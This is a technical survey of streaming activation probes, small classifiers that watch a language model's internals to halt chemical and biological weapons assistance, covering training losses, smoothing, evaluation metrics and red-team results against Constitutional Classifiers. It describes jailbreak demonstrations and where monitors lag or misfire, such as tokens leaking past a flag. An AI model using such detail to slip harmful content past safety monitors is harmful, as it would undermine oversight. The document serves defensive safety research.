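# Streaming safety probes against adaptive jailbreaks in chemistry and biology

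## What a streaming probe is and why it is used for chemical and biological hazards

A streaming safety probe is a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal computations while the model writes and keeps a running score of how likely the conversation is to be harmful. When the score passes a set level, the software around the model can stop the answer before it is finished. Much of the published work aims to stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, although researchers have also built probes against computer crime. Researchers began this work to save money, because the earlier safeguard, a second language model that checked the first, did well against attacks but added almost a quarter to the cost of running the system.

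### Tokens, activations and the probe

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it passes the user's input and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or about 188,000 numbers per token. Normally the model uses these numbers only to produce the next token, and nobody looks at them.

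A probe reuses the language model's activations to detect harmful content. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights in advance from a large set of exchanges, each labeled harmful or harmless. An exchange is a user's input and the model's reply, judged as one unit. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

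Probes depend on harmful and harmless text producing distinguishable activations, which they seem to do. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes with 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's size, on the last layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The probes reached an F1 score (which drops with both missed cases and false alarms) of 99% on one public benchmark of harmful content and 83% on another.

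It is less clear what the probe detects. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the signal to the model's "gut intuitions", which goes further than the evidence. Training leads a probe to use anything in the activations that predicts the label, and a topic's vocabulary may predict it nearly as well as the intent behind a request. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that existing streaming probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so a sensitive technical term in an innocent question can cause a false alarm.

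A streaming probe updates its score at every token, using only the text so far. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer security in which the score climbs from near zero over 19 tokens of a request until it crosses the alert threshold, and the system flags the request at that token. The drawback of this speed is that the probe has to score a text before it is complete. A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same paragraph, and the training method has to allow for that.

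### Other ways to stop a harmful answer

The oldest defence is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It adds no running costs, but it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that where refusal training is the only guardrail, any harmful output it fails to prevent reaches the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that using successful attacks to train harmful behaviour away did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to code.

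The second line of defence is therefore an external classifier, a separate language model used only to judge whether an exchange is harmful. Developers can retrain it without changing the model it guards. But it has to process all the text itself, which takes a lot of computation even when the classifier is small. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that processing one token takes about 8 billion arithmetic operations in a small external model, Gemma 3 4B, and about 377,000 in a probe on every layer of the larger Gemma. The probe therefore needs some 20,000 times fewer operations.

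External language-model classifiers have usually been more accurate than probes used alone, according to Alfano and colleagues. Developers therefore often combine the two in a cascade, in which the probe checks everything and the classifier checks what the probe flags. The gap may be closing, since the group's cyber probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. Probes also have drawbacks besides accuracy. A probe's weights fit only one model, and running it requires access to that model's internals. It also sits inside the system that an attacker is trying to manipulate.

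Designers can choose when a safeguard acts separately from what it reads. Many external classifiers judge only the finished answer, including most openly available ones, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Li and colleagues point out that a service using such a classifier must either show text as the model writes it, so that harmful content leaks before anyone can withdraw it, or make every user wait until the check is done. An external classifier can also stream, as one version of Qwen3Guard does by labelling each token safe, unsafe or controversial. Li and colleagues' streaming monitor was nearly as accurate as full-answer checking after seeing, on average, the first 18% of a response, although their data covered harmful content in general, with no special focus on weapons.

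Even a short delay in stopping a flagged answer can matter a great deal. In a 2025 Anthropic trial run by Sharma and colleagues, the classifier flagged one participant's answers, but the attack still looked like a full success because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### Why chemical and biological weapons

AI companies forbid many uses of their models, but they build their most expensive safeguards for only a few, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all discuss these weapons. Governments take a similar interest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of leading models since November 2023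 in areas critical to national security and public safety.

Most people who might want a chemical or biological weapon lack the training to make one, and a patient, knowledgeable assistant could supply part of that expertise. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company's CBRN threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use these weapons.

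The size of the danger is uncertain. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report, says current models can produce laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions. It also repeats the report's caution that nobody knows how much this adds to real-world risk, because making a weapon involves practical obstacles that text can't remove. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the same report as finding that AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers", and adds that several major developers released systems with additional safeguards in 2025. The case for these safeguards therefore rests more on the size of the possible harm than on a measured probability. When the danger is uncertain, a filter that adds 1% to costs is much easier to justify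 than one that adds 24%.

In this domain, AI laboratories worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions, and less about a lucky prompt that extracts one answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs an attack that works reliably, because novices cannot check scientific claims. It also has to work on nearly every question they will need to ask, because making a weapon takes many steps. The answers must be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is of little use at the bench. A universal jailbreak meets all of these conditions and in effect turns the guarded model into an unguarded one.

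Sharma and colleagues quantify the argument with a deliberately crude probability model. Suppose a project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a novice helped by an unguarded AI model gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. With a safeguard in place, they assume that the attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail, which gives a 50% chance of success, on the other 40%. They base this on the best performance in their red teaming (paid or invited attempts to break a safeguard to measure it). The average chance of success per step is then 77%, and 0.77 to the power of 50 is about two in a million. Sampling from the same probability model, they report a median 100,000-fold reduction in the chance of finishing.

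The result depends heavily on the number of steps. For a five-step project, the same arithmetic gives 77% without the safeguard and 27% with it, which is less than a threefold reduction. The model also treats each step as independent and allows no second tries, whereas a real novice could notice a failure and ask again. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, but it does explain why a safeguard that sometimes fails can still be worth having, provided its failures are unpredictable.

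No safeguard so far rules out universal jailbreaks. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That is progress, but several hours is still less than a day's work for a specialist.

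### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Streaming probes for weapons content developed from an earlier system that used external classifiers and no probes. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for training these classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to generate a large set of synthetic questions and answers from the list, then translated and paraphrased these and rewrote them in the form of known jailbreaks. They used this data to train one classifier that screened the user's input and another that screened the model's output as it was generated and could halt it at any token.

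The team first invited 405 people to try to jailbreak a prototype, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

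A second version used smaller classifiers, a much longer list of harmless topics and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running costs rose by 23.7%. The classifier also mostly stopped the text in time. In a separate check of 10,000 attack outputs, Sharma and colleagues found 117 in which the text a user would have seen before the cut was already harmful.

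These two sets of results come from different systems. The one that withstood thousands of hours of human effort refused 44% of traffic, and the version practical enough to deploy had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic partly addressed this in February 2025 with a week-long public demonstration of the new technique, in which people tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration favoured the attackers because an automatic grader gave them immediate feedback on whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defence, would get slower feedback from a live service and might face a defence that changes too.

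Probes are meant to reduce the 23.7% compute overhead. Sharma and colleagues estimated that figure from token prices and a sample of real traffic, in which the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average output about 600. The classifiers had to process all of those tokens again, even though the guarded model had already computed activations for them. Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried reusing those activations to screen prompts for biological-weapons content. A simple probe performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra compute. They warned that nobody had yet attacked the probe directly. Anthropic puts the added compute of the 2026 follow-up system, which uses a probe as its first stage, at roughly 1%.

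### How to score a monitor

A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also disturbs more innocent users.

Because harmful exchanges are very rare, even small false-positive rates matter a lot. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic. For example, a hypothetical service might have a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and a monitor that catches nine of the ten.

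| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Alarms that are correct | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 57 |

A false-positive rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms alongside nine real cases. Catching the tenth case would hardly change the bottom row; only a lower false-positive rate would. Even at 0.05%, nearly every alarm concerns somebody who did nothing wrong, and on a chemistry or biology filter many of those people are likely to be students and scientists.

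Researchers often prefer a single score that does not depend on one choice of threshold. They usually use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC weights all false-positive rates from 0 to 100% equally, although nobody would run a service at most of them. For example, a monitor that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, has an AUROC of 0.99. On the invented service, it would catch nothing at any setting with fewer than 10,000 false alarms.

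Log-space AUROC corrects for this. It covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and plots them on a logarithmic axis, so the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. The imaginary monitor scores 0.50 on it, and random guessing scores about 0.02. Real probes show the same kind of drop. On biology tests with Llama 3.1, the best probe that He and colleagues built had an AUROC of 98.21% and a log-space AUROC of 82.15%. The problem looks almost solved if judged by AUROC alone, but the log-space score shows how much detection the probe loses when false alarms have to be rare.

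Neither score gives a monitor a fixed false-positive rate, because that rate depends on who is using the service. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Log-space AUROC also does not cover false-positive rates below 0.1%, while the probe-based system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested on live traffic flagged only 0.05% of queries. Measuring performance at such low rates takes a lot of harmless text. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations, the size Anthropic used in 2025, would contain two or three false alarms.

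## How a probe turns activations into a running score

### The score at one token

At each token, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the language model's activations:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant added to every score. The total, zₜ, is a logit, a score that can take any value. The sigmoid function converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05. Most of the arithmetic that follows uses logits because they are easier to add and average.

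The probe reads only one token's activations at a time, but these contain some information about the earlier text because the language model's layers carry information forward from earlier tokens. For example, the activations for the word "it" can reflect what "it" refers to. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so the probe can give a score while the model is still writing.

Probes differ in which layers' activations they use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the activations of every layer into one list, and found that probes on fewer layers did worse. Google DeepMind's probes against computer crime, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), use a single layer from the middle of the model. Storing the activations from every layer of Gemma 3 27B for one 3,000-token exchange would take more than a gigabyte at two bytes per number.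 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore recompute activations during training instead of storing them. Kramár and colleagues keep their single-layer activations on disk, which lets them try many probe designs quickly.

He et al. compared places in the model where a probe can read activations. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token by itself. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which most earlier probes read. He et al. got better results by reading the separate outputs. Attention outputs worked best for biology on two of their three models, and MLP outputs worked best for chemistry on all three. They offer no firm explanation for the difference, so a developer would probably have to test the options again for each new model.

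### One label for thousands of predictions

Each exchange in the training data has a single label, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. He and colleagues' CBRN exchanges average about 3,000 tokens, so the probe gets only one label for about every 3,000 predictions it makes.

The mean probe that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried in 2025 avoids this problem by averaging the activations over the whole prompt and training on that average, so there is one prediction for each label. It did badly on long inputs, where the dangerous content may be a tiny part of the text. For example, if 30 tokens out of 3,000 have a logit of 5 and the rest have −3, the average is −2.9, almost the same as for a text with nothing harmful in it.

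The team addressed this by changing the scoring and leaving the training as it was. They scored each token separately, smoothed the scores and took the highest value. This worked much better, and in principle it could run as text arrives, although they used it only on prompts. But the training still didn't teach the probe what score to give a single token.

Another option is to give every token its exchange's label and train on all the tokens. The usual training objective is binary cross-entropy. If p is the probe's probability of harm at a token, the loss is −ln p for a token in a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a token in a harmless one. The loss is near zero when the probe is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss.

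Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imagined exchanges that have the same opening. Suppose both begin with the same question about enzymes and the same harmless first paragraph, then one moves on to dangerous instructions and the other to a homework answer. At the end of the shared paragraph, the probe receives identical activations, so it must give both exchanges the same score p. One exchange is labeled harmful and the other harmless, so their combined loss is −ln p − ln(1 − p). At p = 0.05, a sensible score for a paragraph about enzymes, the loss is 3.05. At p = 0.5 it is 1.39, its minimum. Training therefore pushes the harmless paragraph's score up to 0.5.

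A score of 0.5 is an accurate forecast of the label in training, since half of the training exchanges with that opening turned out to be harmful. But a filter that can stop an answer at any token needs a score that reflects whether the text so far is already bad enough to stop. The forecast would also be too high on real traffic, because the 2025 training set was split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas nearly everyone who asks a real service about enzymes has an ordinary reason.

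### The softmax-weighted loss

Constitutional Classifiers++ deals with this in two steps. The first is to smooth the logits during training, replacing each one with the mean of the latest 16:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the logits over a 16-token window keeps one token with an unusually high logit from making a whole exchange look harmful, because the other 15 logits lower the mean. Training skips the first 15 positions, which lack a full window. For an exchange shorter than 16 tokens, training averages all its logits and makes one prediction.

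The second step is to stop treating all positions as equally important. The cost of an exchange becomes a weighted sum:

L = Σₜ uₜ · ℓ(y, sₜ), where uₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

Here y is the exchange's label, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss at one position, and uₜ is that position's share of the total weight. The shares add up to 1, and because they grow exponentially with the score, the highest-scoring positions get most of the weight. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weight is. As τ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position. When τ is very large, all positions count equally and the formula becomes plain cross-entropy. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set τ to 1.

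Softmax weights let the probe score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss. Suppose the probe gives four positions in such an exchange the smoothed scores −4, −4, 0 and 3, where the first two belong to the opening. With equal weights, the average loss is 2.19, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's scores up. With softmax weights, each opening position gets less than 0.1% of the weight and the last position gets 95%, so the loss falls to 0.09.

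In a harmless exchange, the same weighting has the opposite effect. If the scores are −4, −4, 3 and −4, the mistaken 3 gets 99.7% of the weight, and the loss is 3.04, compared with 0.78 under equal weights. This heavy penalty suits a streaming filter, since one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that the weights must depend on the signed score. If they depended only on its magnitude, the confident −4 in the opening of a harmful exchange would get a large weight and a large loss, and the original problem would return.

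The running score does not estimate how likely the whole exchange is to turn out harmful, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of harm. Developers have to pick the alarm threshold by measuring how often the probe flags harmless text. For their comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues picked thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Their team also tried two objectives that Anthropic's 2025 paper had proposed. One uses the highest score so far as the prediction at every position. This matches how a streaming filter behaves, since the rest of an answer never appears once the filter stops it. But only the highest-scoring position so far influences training at each position, which can make learning unreliable. The other objective starts with token-by-token predictions and gradually shifts to the running maximum. The softmax-weighted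 loss with smoothing did better than both on recorded attacks. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse.

The type of label seems to have mattered less. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained the final probe on graded scores from a full-size classifier, built from the same model the probe guards, and got similar results with yes-or-no labels. They used only about a quarter of their exchanges because more data didn't improve the results.

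### The moving average at run time

When the probe is in use, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average:

eₜ = γ · zₜ + (1 − γ) · eₜ₋₁

Each new score is a weighted average of the current token's logit and the previous score, where γ is the weight on the current token. This moving average is more convenient than a sliding mean because it stores one number for each conversation in progress instead of the last 16 logits. The team never tried training with the moving average, because the sliding mean already worked well and was easy to implement.

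So the probe trains on one kind of smoothing and runs on another, though the two are close with a suitable γ. He and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which gives the evidence in the running average a mean age of nine tokens, compared with 7.5 for a 16-token mean. The 2025 probe used γ = 0.5, which gives the current token as much weight as all earlier tokens combined. It also averaged probabilities, while the later designs average logits. When He and colleagues tested values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, detection got worse with every increase. They tried nothing below 0.1, so the best value may be lower still.

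### Asking for more than one piece of evidence

The softmax weights also have a weakness. Early in training, all scores are near zero, so every position has about the same weight. Once some positions score higher, they get more of the weight and therefore more of the training. If sensitive technical terms are the first to score higher, the probe may come to rely on them, which would explain the false alarms that He and colleagues found. They argue that more harmless training examples will not fix the problem, because Constitutional Classifiers++ already trained on plenty of harmless science.

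Their first change, Top-K pooling, alters how the scores of an exchange become one prediction. They keep the 16-token means, average the K highest in the exchange, and apply ordinary cross-entropy to that average, using K = 8. The eight highest-scoring windows must therefore average high for the probe to call an exchange harmful, and low for it to call the exchange harmless. Results were worse with K = 4, which they attribute to isolated peaks getting through, and also with K = 16, probably because weak windows dilute the strong ones.

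The second change adds a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges:

V = Σₜ qₜ (sₜ − μ)² / Σₜ qₜ, where qₜ is the sigmoid of sₜ / 2

V is the variance of the window scores around their weighted mean μ, with more weight on the windows that look suspicious. The full loss for an exchange is the Top-K cross-entropy, plus 0.01 times V if the label is harmless. One alarming word in a harmless conversation tends to produce a bump in otherwise low scores, which the penalty flattens.

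The penalty doesn't apply to harmful exchanges because the evidence of harm in them can be uneven. A user may make a dangerous request, chat about something else and then return to the request, and flattening those scores would erase real signals. When He and colleagues applied the penalty to every exchange in their chemistry tests, two of the three models did worse than with no penalty, and the third did about the same.

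With a factor of 0.01, the penalty is small. If half the weight in a harmless exchange lies on windows scoring −5 and half on windows scoring −1, V is 4 and the penalty is 0.04. The loss for wrongly calling the exchange harmful is much larger, about 3 at a score of 3. The loss for a correct prediction at a score of −3 is about the same size as the penalty, so the penalty mostly affects exchanges that the probe already classifies correctly.

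The penalty reduces the overall spread of scores. He and colleagues describe it as encouraging agreement among neighbouring tokens, but that isn't quite what the formula does, because shuffling the windows would leave V unchanged. Neighbours have similar scores because their windows overlap.

He and colleagues use Top-K pooling and the variance penalty only during training, to find better weights, because the eight highest-scoring windows of an exchange are known only at the end. In use, their probe computes a logit at each token and smooths it, as the earlier probe does.

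### A worked example

An invented example shows what each kind of averaging does. Three texts each have 60 tokens, all with a logit of −3 except in the middle. The first text has a single token there with a logit of 5, as a pathogen's name might have in a crossword clue. The second has 16 consecutive tokens at 2, and the third has 30, as if the text had turned to instructions.

| Text | Highest single token | Highest 16-token mean | Mean of the 8 highest windows |
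|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 5 | 5.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 16 tokens in a row at 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30 tokens in a row at 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The single-token maximum reverses the correct order, ranking the crossword clue as the most dangerous of the three texts. The 16-token mean scores it far below the other two. If the other 15 tokens in a window stay at their background level, one token would need a logit above 45 to bring the window's mean above zero.

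The Top-K average does not further reduce the effect of the isolated spike. A window starts at every token, so the spike belongs to 16 windows, including all eight of the highest. The average does lower the score of the 16-token run, which completely fills only one window. A run must last 23 tokens to fill eight.

This is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' explanation that Top-K protects the probe from isolated peaks by requiring several supporting windows. By the arithmetic, the 16-token mean provides that protection, and Top-K discounts short phrases. Still, replacing the softmax weights with Top-K produced most of their improvement on biology tests. Top-K may help because it divides the training signal equally among eight windows, whereas the softmax weights can favour a few.

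### Stability costs a few tokens

Smoothing also makes the probe slower to react. The next table uses the first and third texts again, with an alarm threshold of zero. It gives the highest running score from the isolated spike and how many tokens into the 30-token run the alarm sounds.

| Running score | Peak from the isolated spike | Alarm during the 30-token run |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 5.0 (false alarm) | 1st token |
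| Moving average, γ = 0.5 | 1.0 (false alarm) | 2nd token |
| Moving average, γ = 0.1 | −2.2 | 9th token |
| 16-token mean | −2.5 | 10th token |
| 16-token mean, then moving average with γ = 0.1 | −2.6 | 18th token |

The two fast scores detect the run almost immediately, but they also stop the crossword clue. The slower ones don't stop the clue, but they let through 8 to 17 tokens of the run, roughly a clause or a short sentence. The last row applies the moving average on top of the 16-token means, as He and colleagues' formula does, although their token-by-token analysis applies it to the raw logits. Combining the two nearly doubles the delay and barely lowers the spike further.

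A higher logit triggers the alarm sooner. If the run had a logit of 6 instead of 2, the 16-token mean would raise the alarm at the 6th token and the moving average with γ = 0.1 at the 4th. The probe also scores the user's question, so an openly dangerous request may set off the alarm before the model writes anything. The delay matters most when the question looks innocent and the harm appears only in the reply. Even then, 17 tokens is far fewer than the 128 that leaked in Anthropic's 2025 trial.

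The software that runs the model can add its own delay. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on live models. The library can run a probe inline, as part of generating each token, which lets the probe cancel the request. It can also run the probe asynchronously, alongside the model, which slows nothing down but only records what the probe finds. Even with an inline probe, a cancelled request doesn't stop instantly on vLLM, a widely used system for serving language models. vLLM schedules a whole step of work before it checks for cancellations, so Khatri expects at least one extra token after the alarm, and a few more under heavy load.

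A service can hide the delay in scoring by holding back each token until its score arrives, as Alfano and colleagues did when they measured the speed of their cyber probe. The delay from smoothing remains, because the first tokens of a harmful passage get smoothed scores below the threshold and the service releases them.

### Designs with other kinds of memory

The moving average discounts all earlier inputs at one fixed rate. Several groups have built probes that are trained to select which information to retain.

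An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts, and then takes a weighted average of the token scores. That appears to require the whole text, but Kramár and colleagues show how to update the average one token at a time:

new average = old average + β · (new token's score − old average)

Here β is the new token's share of all the weight assigned so far. The running score is a moving average whose rate depends on the content, and the probe needs to store only two numbers for each set of attention weights. However, the total weight only grows, so after a very long harmless text, even a token that the probe rates as important has a small share and barely moves the average.

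Kramár and colleagues also take attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and use the highest window average as the score, so that earlier text cannot dilute a dangerous passage. Instead of averaging, their MultiMax probe computes several scores at each token and adds up the highest value each score reaches. According to Alfano and colleagues' survey of published designs, OpenAI's probe keeps the attention average but gradually reduces the weight of older tokens.

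Alfano and colleagues' own probe uses a small recurrent network that compresses the 5,120 activations of a single layer into 64 numbers and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers at each token. Training determines how much of the memory to keep and how much to overwrite, so the probe can retain information from an earlier request while it scores a later reply. The score can also fall again, which Alfano and colleagues wanted because a model's refusal of a harmful request should not count as harmful.

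*TRACE* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its recurrent detector estimates a small risk qₜ at each token and accumulates them:

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

This total can never go down, which suits it to detecting harm that builds up in small pieces. In a moving average, the earlier pieces would fade. But harmless text also raises the total. If every token carried a risk of 0.1%, the total would reach 63% after 1,000 tokens, so this kind of detector needs extremely low estimates for ordinary text.

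Even with a recurrent memory, a probe still has only one label per exchange to train on. Alfano and colleagues addressed this by producing finer labels. A language model divides each training conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation. It labels each chunk using what came before as context, but leaves doubtful ones unlabelled. The training set contains more than a million labelled chunks. The loss within each chunk is a version of the softmax-weighted loss with a much lower temperature of 0.1, which gives the highest-scoring tokens even more weight.

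They also compared probes that differed only in whether they were trained on chunk labels or on one label per conversation. The probes trained on chunk labels were far better at locating harmful passages, while those trained on conversation labels were slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. Locating the passage matters more for a filter that has to interrupt an answer at the right moment. The cheaper conversation labels may be good enough for deciding which conversations a person should review later.

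Alfano and colleagues' results also complicate the case for smoothing. They tried six kinds of probe with either no smoothing or a four-token mean, and four of the six did better without smoothing in validation, including one that has no memory of its own. Chunk labels may explain this, since they already mark where the harm is and so leave less confusion for smoothing to correct. But the team tried no window longer than four tokens, and its data was about computer crime, so the result doesn't overturn the finding that 16 tokens worked best for weapons content.

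Even with finer labels, some alarms came late. Among 2,828 harmful test conversations, the first alarm came within the first harmful chunk in 1,586, after it in 795, and before it in 279. The other 168 set off no alarm. Some early alarms may be correct, because Alfano and colleagues examined flagged chunks that were labeled harmless and found that many of those in harmful conversations appeared to contain harmful content.

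### The cost of one token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, which gives Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' figure of about 377,000 operations per token. Their figure of 8 billion for a small external classifier assumes roughly two operations for each of its 4 billion parameters. That estimate leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text, so it slightly understates the classifier's total. The exact layer count makes little difference, because doubling it would still leave the probe using about 10,000 times fewer operations than the classifier.

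Smoothing adds almost no computation, since a moving average takes three operations per token. The learned memories require more but stay in the same range. Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe reads only one layer but has about 350,000 parameters, so at two operations per parameter it takes about 700,000 operations per token.

These counts cover only arithmetic, but a running service also has to get the activations out of the model. Khatri estimates the delay an inline probe adds at each step by multiplying the number of activation lists it collects by the time needed to copy one list and run the probe on it. In that library, a probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B would collect 46 lists per token, compared with one for a single-layer probe. Reading every layer can therefore slow a service down even when the arithmetic takes almost no time.

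## Detection measured on recorded attacks

The easiest way to test a probe is offline. Researchers run the language model on stored collections of attacks and harmless text, and count how many of each the probe flags. They can repeat the test whenever they change the probe, and compare several monitors on the same text. The scores depend heavily on where the attacks came from and which harmless text the researchers chose for comparison.

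### How large a classifier a probe can match

In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how big a separate classifier has to be to match a probe, using Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family of models. The probes read the activations of the largest model. The baselines were classifiers made from that model and from four smaller ones, which cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run. The probes and baselines all trained on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. None of them had access to the model's replies.

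The harmful test set contained about 6,500 prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions from a fixed list. The team disguised these using both methods that the training data had covered and new ones. The other 2,500 came from the red teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers. The harmless test set included OR-Bench, a public benchmark with many prompts that only sound dangerous, so the team expected more false alarms than a real service would see.

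The moving-average probe and the suffix probe both had a log-space AUROC between those of the 2% and 9% classifiers. The moving-average probe uses the highest smoothed score. The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads only the activations at the question's last token. The two performed about equally well, but processing the added question takes roughly 3% of the model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the moving-average probe. (These percentages are illustrative because Anthropic does not publish the model's architecture.) The mean probe did worse than even the 0.6% classifier.

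The best low-compute monitor that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested was a classifier rather than a probe. They made it by retraining only the last layer of the largest model, and it slightly outperformed the 25% classifier while using about as much compute as one extra layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. On text that resembled the training data, these partly retrained classifiers did no better than much smaller models. They did better only on unfamiliar attacks, apparently because they were built on a larger model. A probe uses the same large model's activations, which may be why such a simple calculation can perform comparably to a whole language model.

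The comparison could be biased in either direction. The team trained each small model on an amount of data proportional to its size, and says that longer training would have made these baselines stronger. The test set also includes a red-team prompt only if the original system's output classifier judged the reply harmful, so it omits any attack that completely fooled that classifier.

### High-stakes conversations

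In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect a much broader category, any conversation whose text suggests that significant harm might follow. They trained several probe designs on synthetic conversations and tested them on real data. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, with about a millionth of the computation.

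*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes how the team tried to stop the probes from relying on giveaway words such as "emergency". They trained a simple word-counting classifier on the synthetic data and removed the examples it classified most confidently. The six test sets included medical transcripts, mental health discussions, records of software agents using tools, and attempts in several languages to provoke harmful answers. Attention probes and softmax probes, which both give some tokens more weight than others, performed best.

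A probe on a single layer could plausibly use a million times less compute than a small external classifier. By the counting method in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, such a probe on Gemma 3 27B takes about 8,000 operations per token, while a probe on every layer uses 20,000 times less compute than the classifier. The difference between the two probes hardly matters in practice, because once monitoring takes a thousandth of the main model's compute, a further thousandfold reduction barely changes the total and accuracy becomes far more important.

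The accuracy results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the test conversations, and human checkers agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time. The checkers agreed with one another only 77.6% of the time, so the labels are about as good as one could expect for such a vague category. But if more than one label in ten is open to dispute, nobody can measure a false-positive rate of 1% with much confidence.

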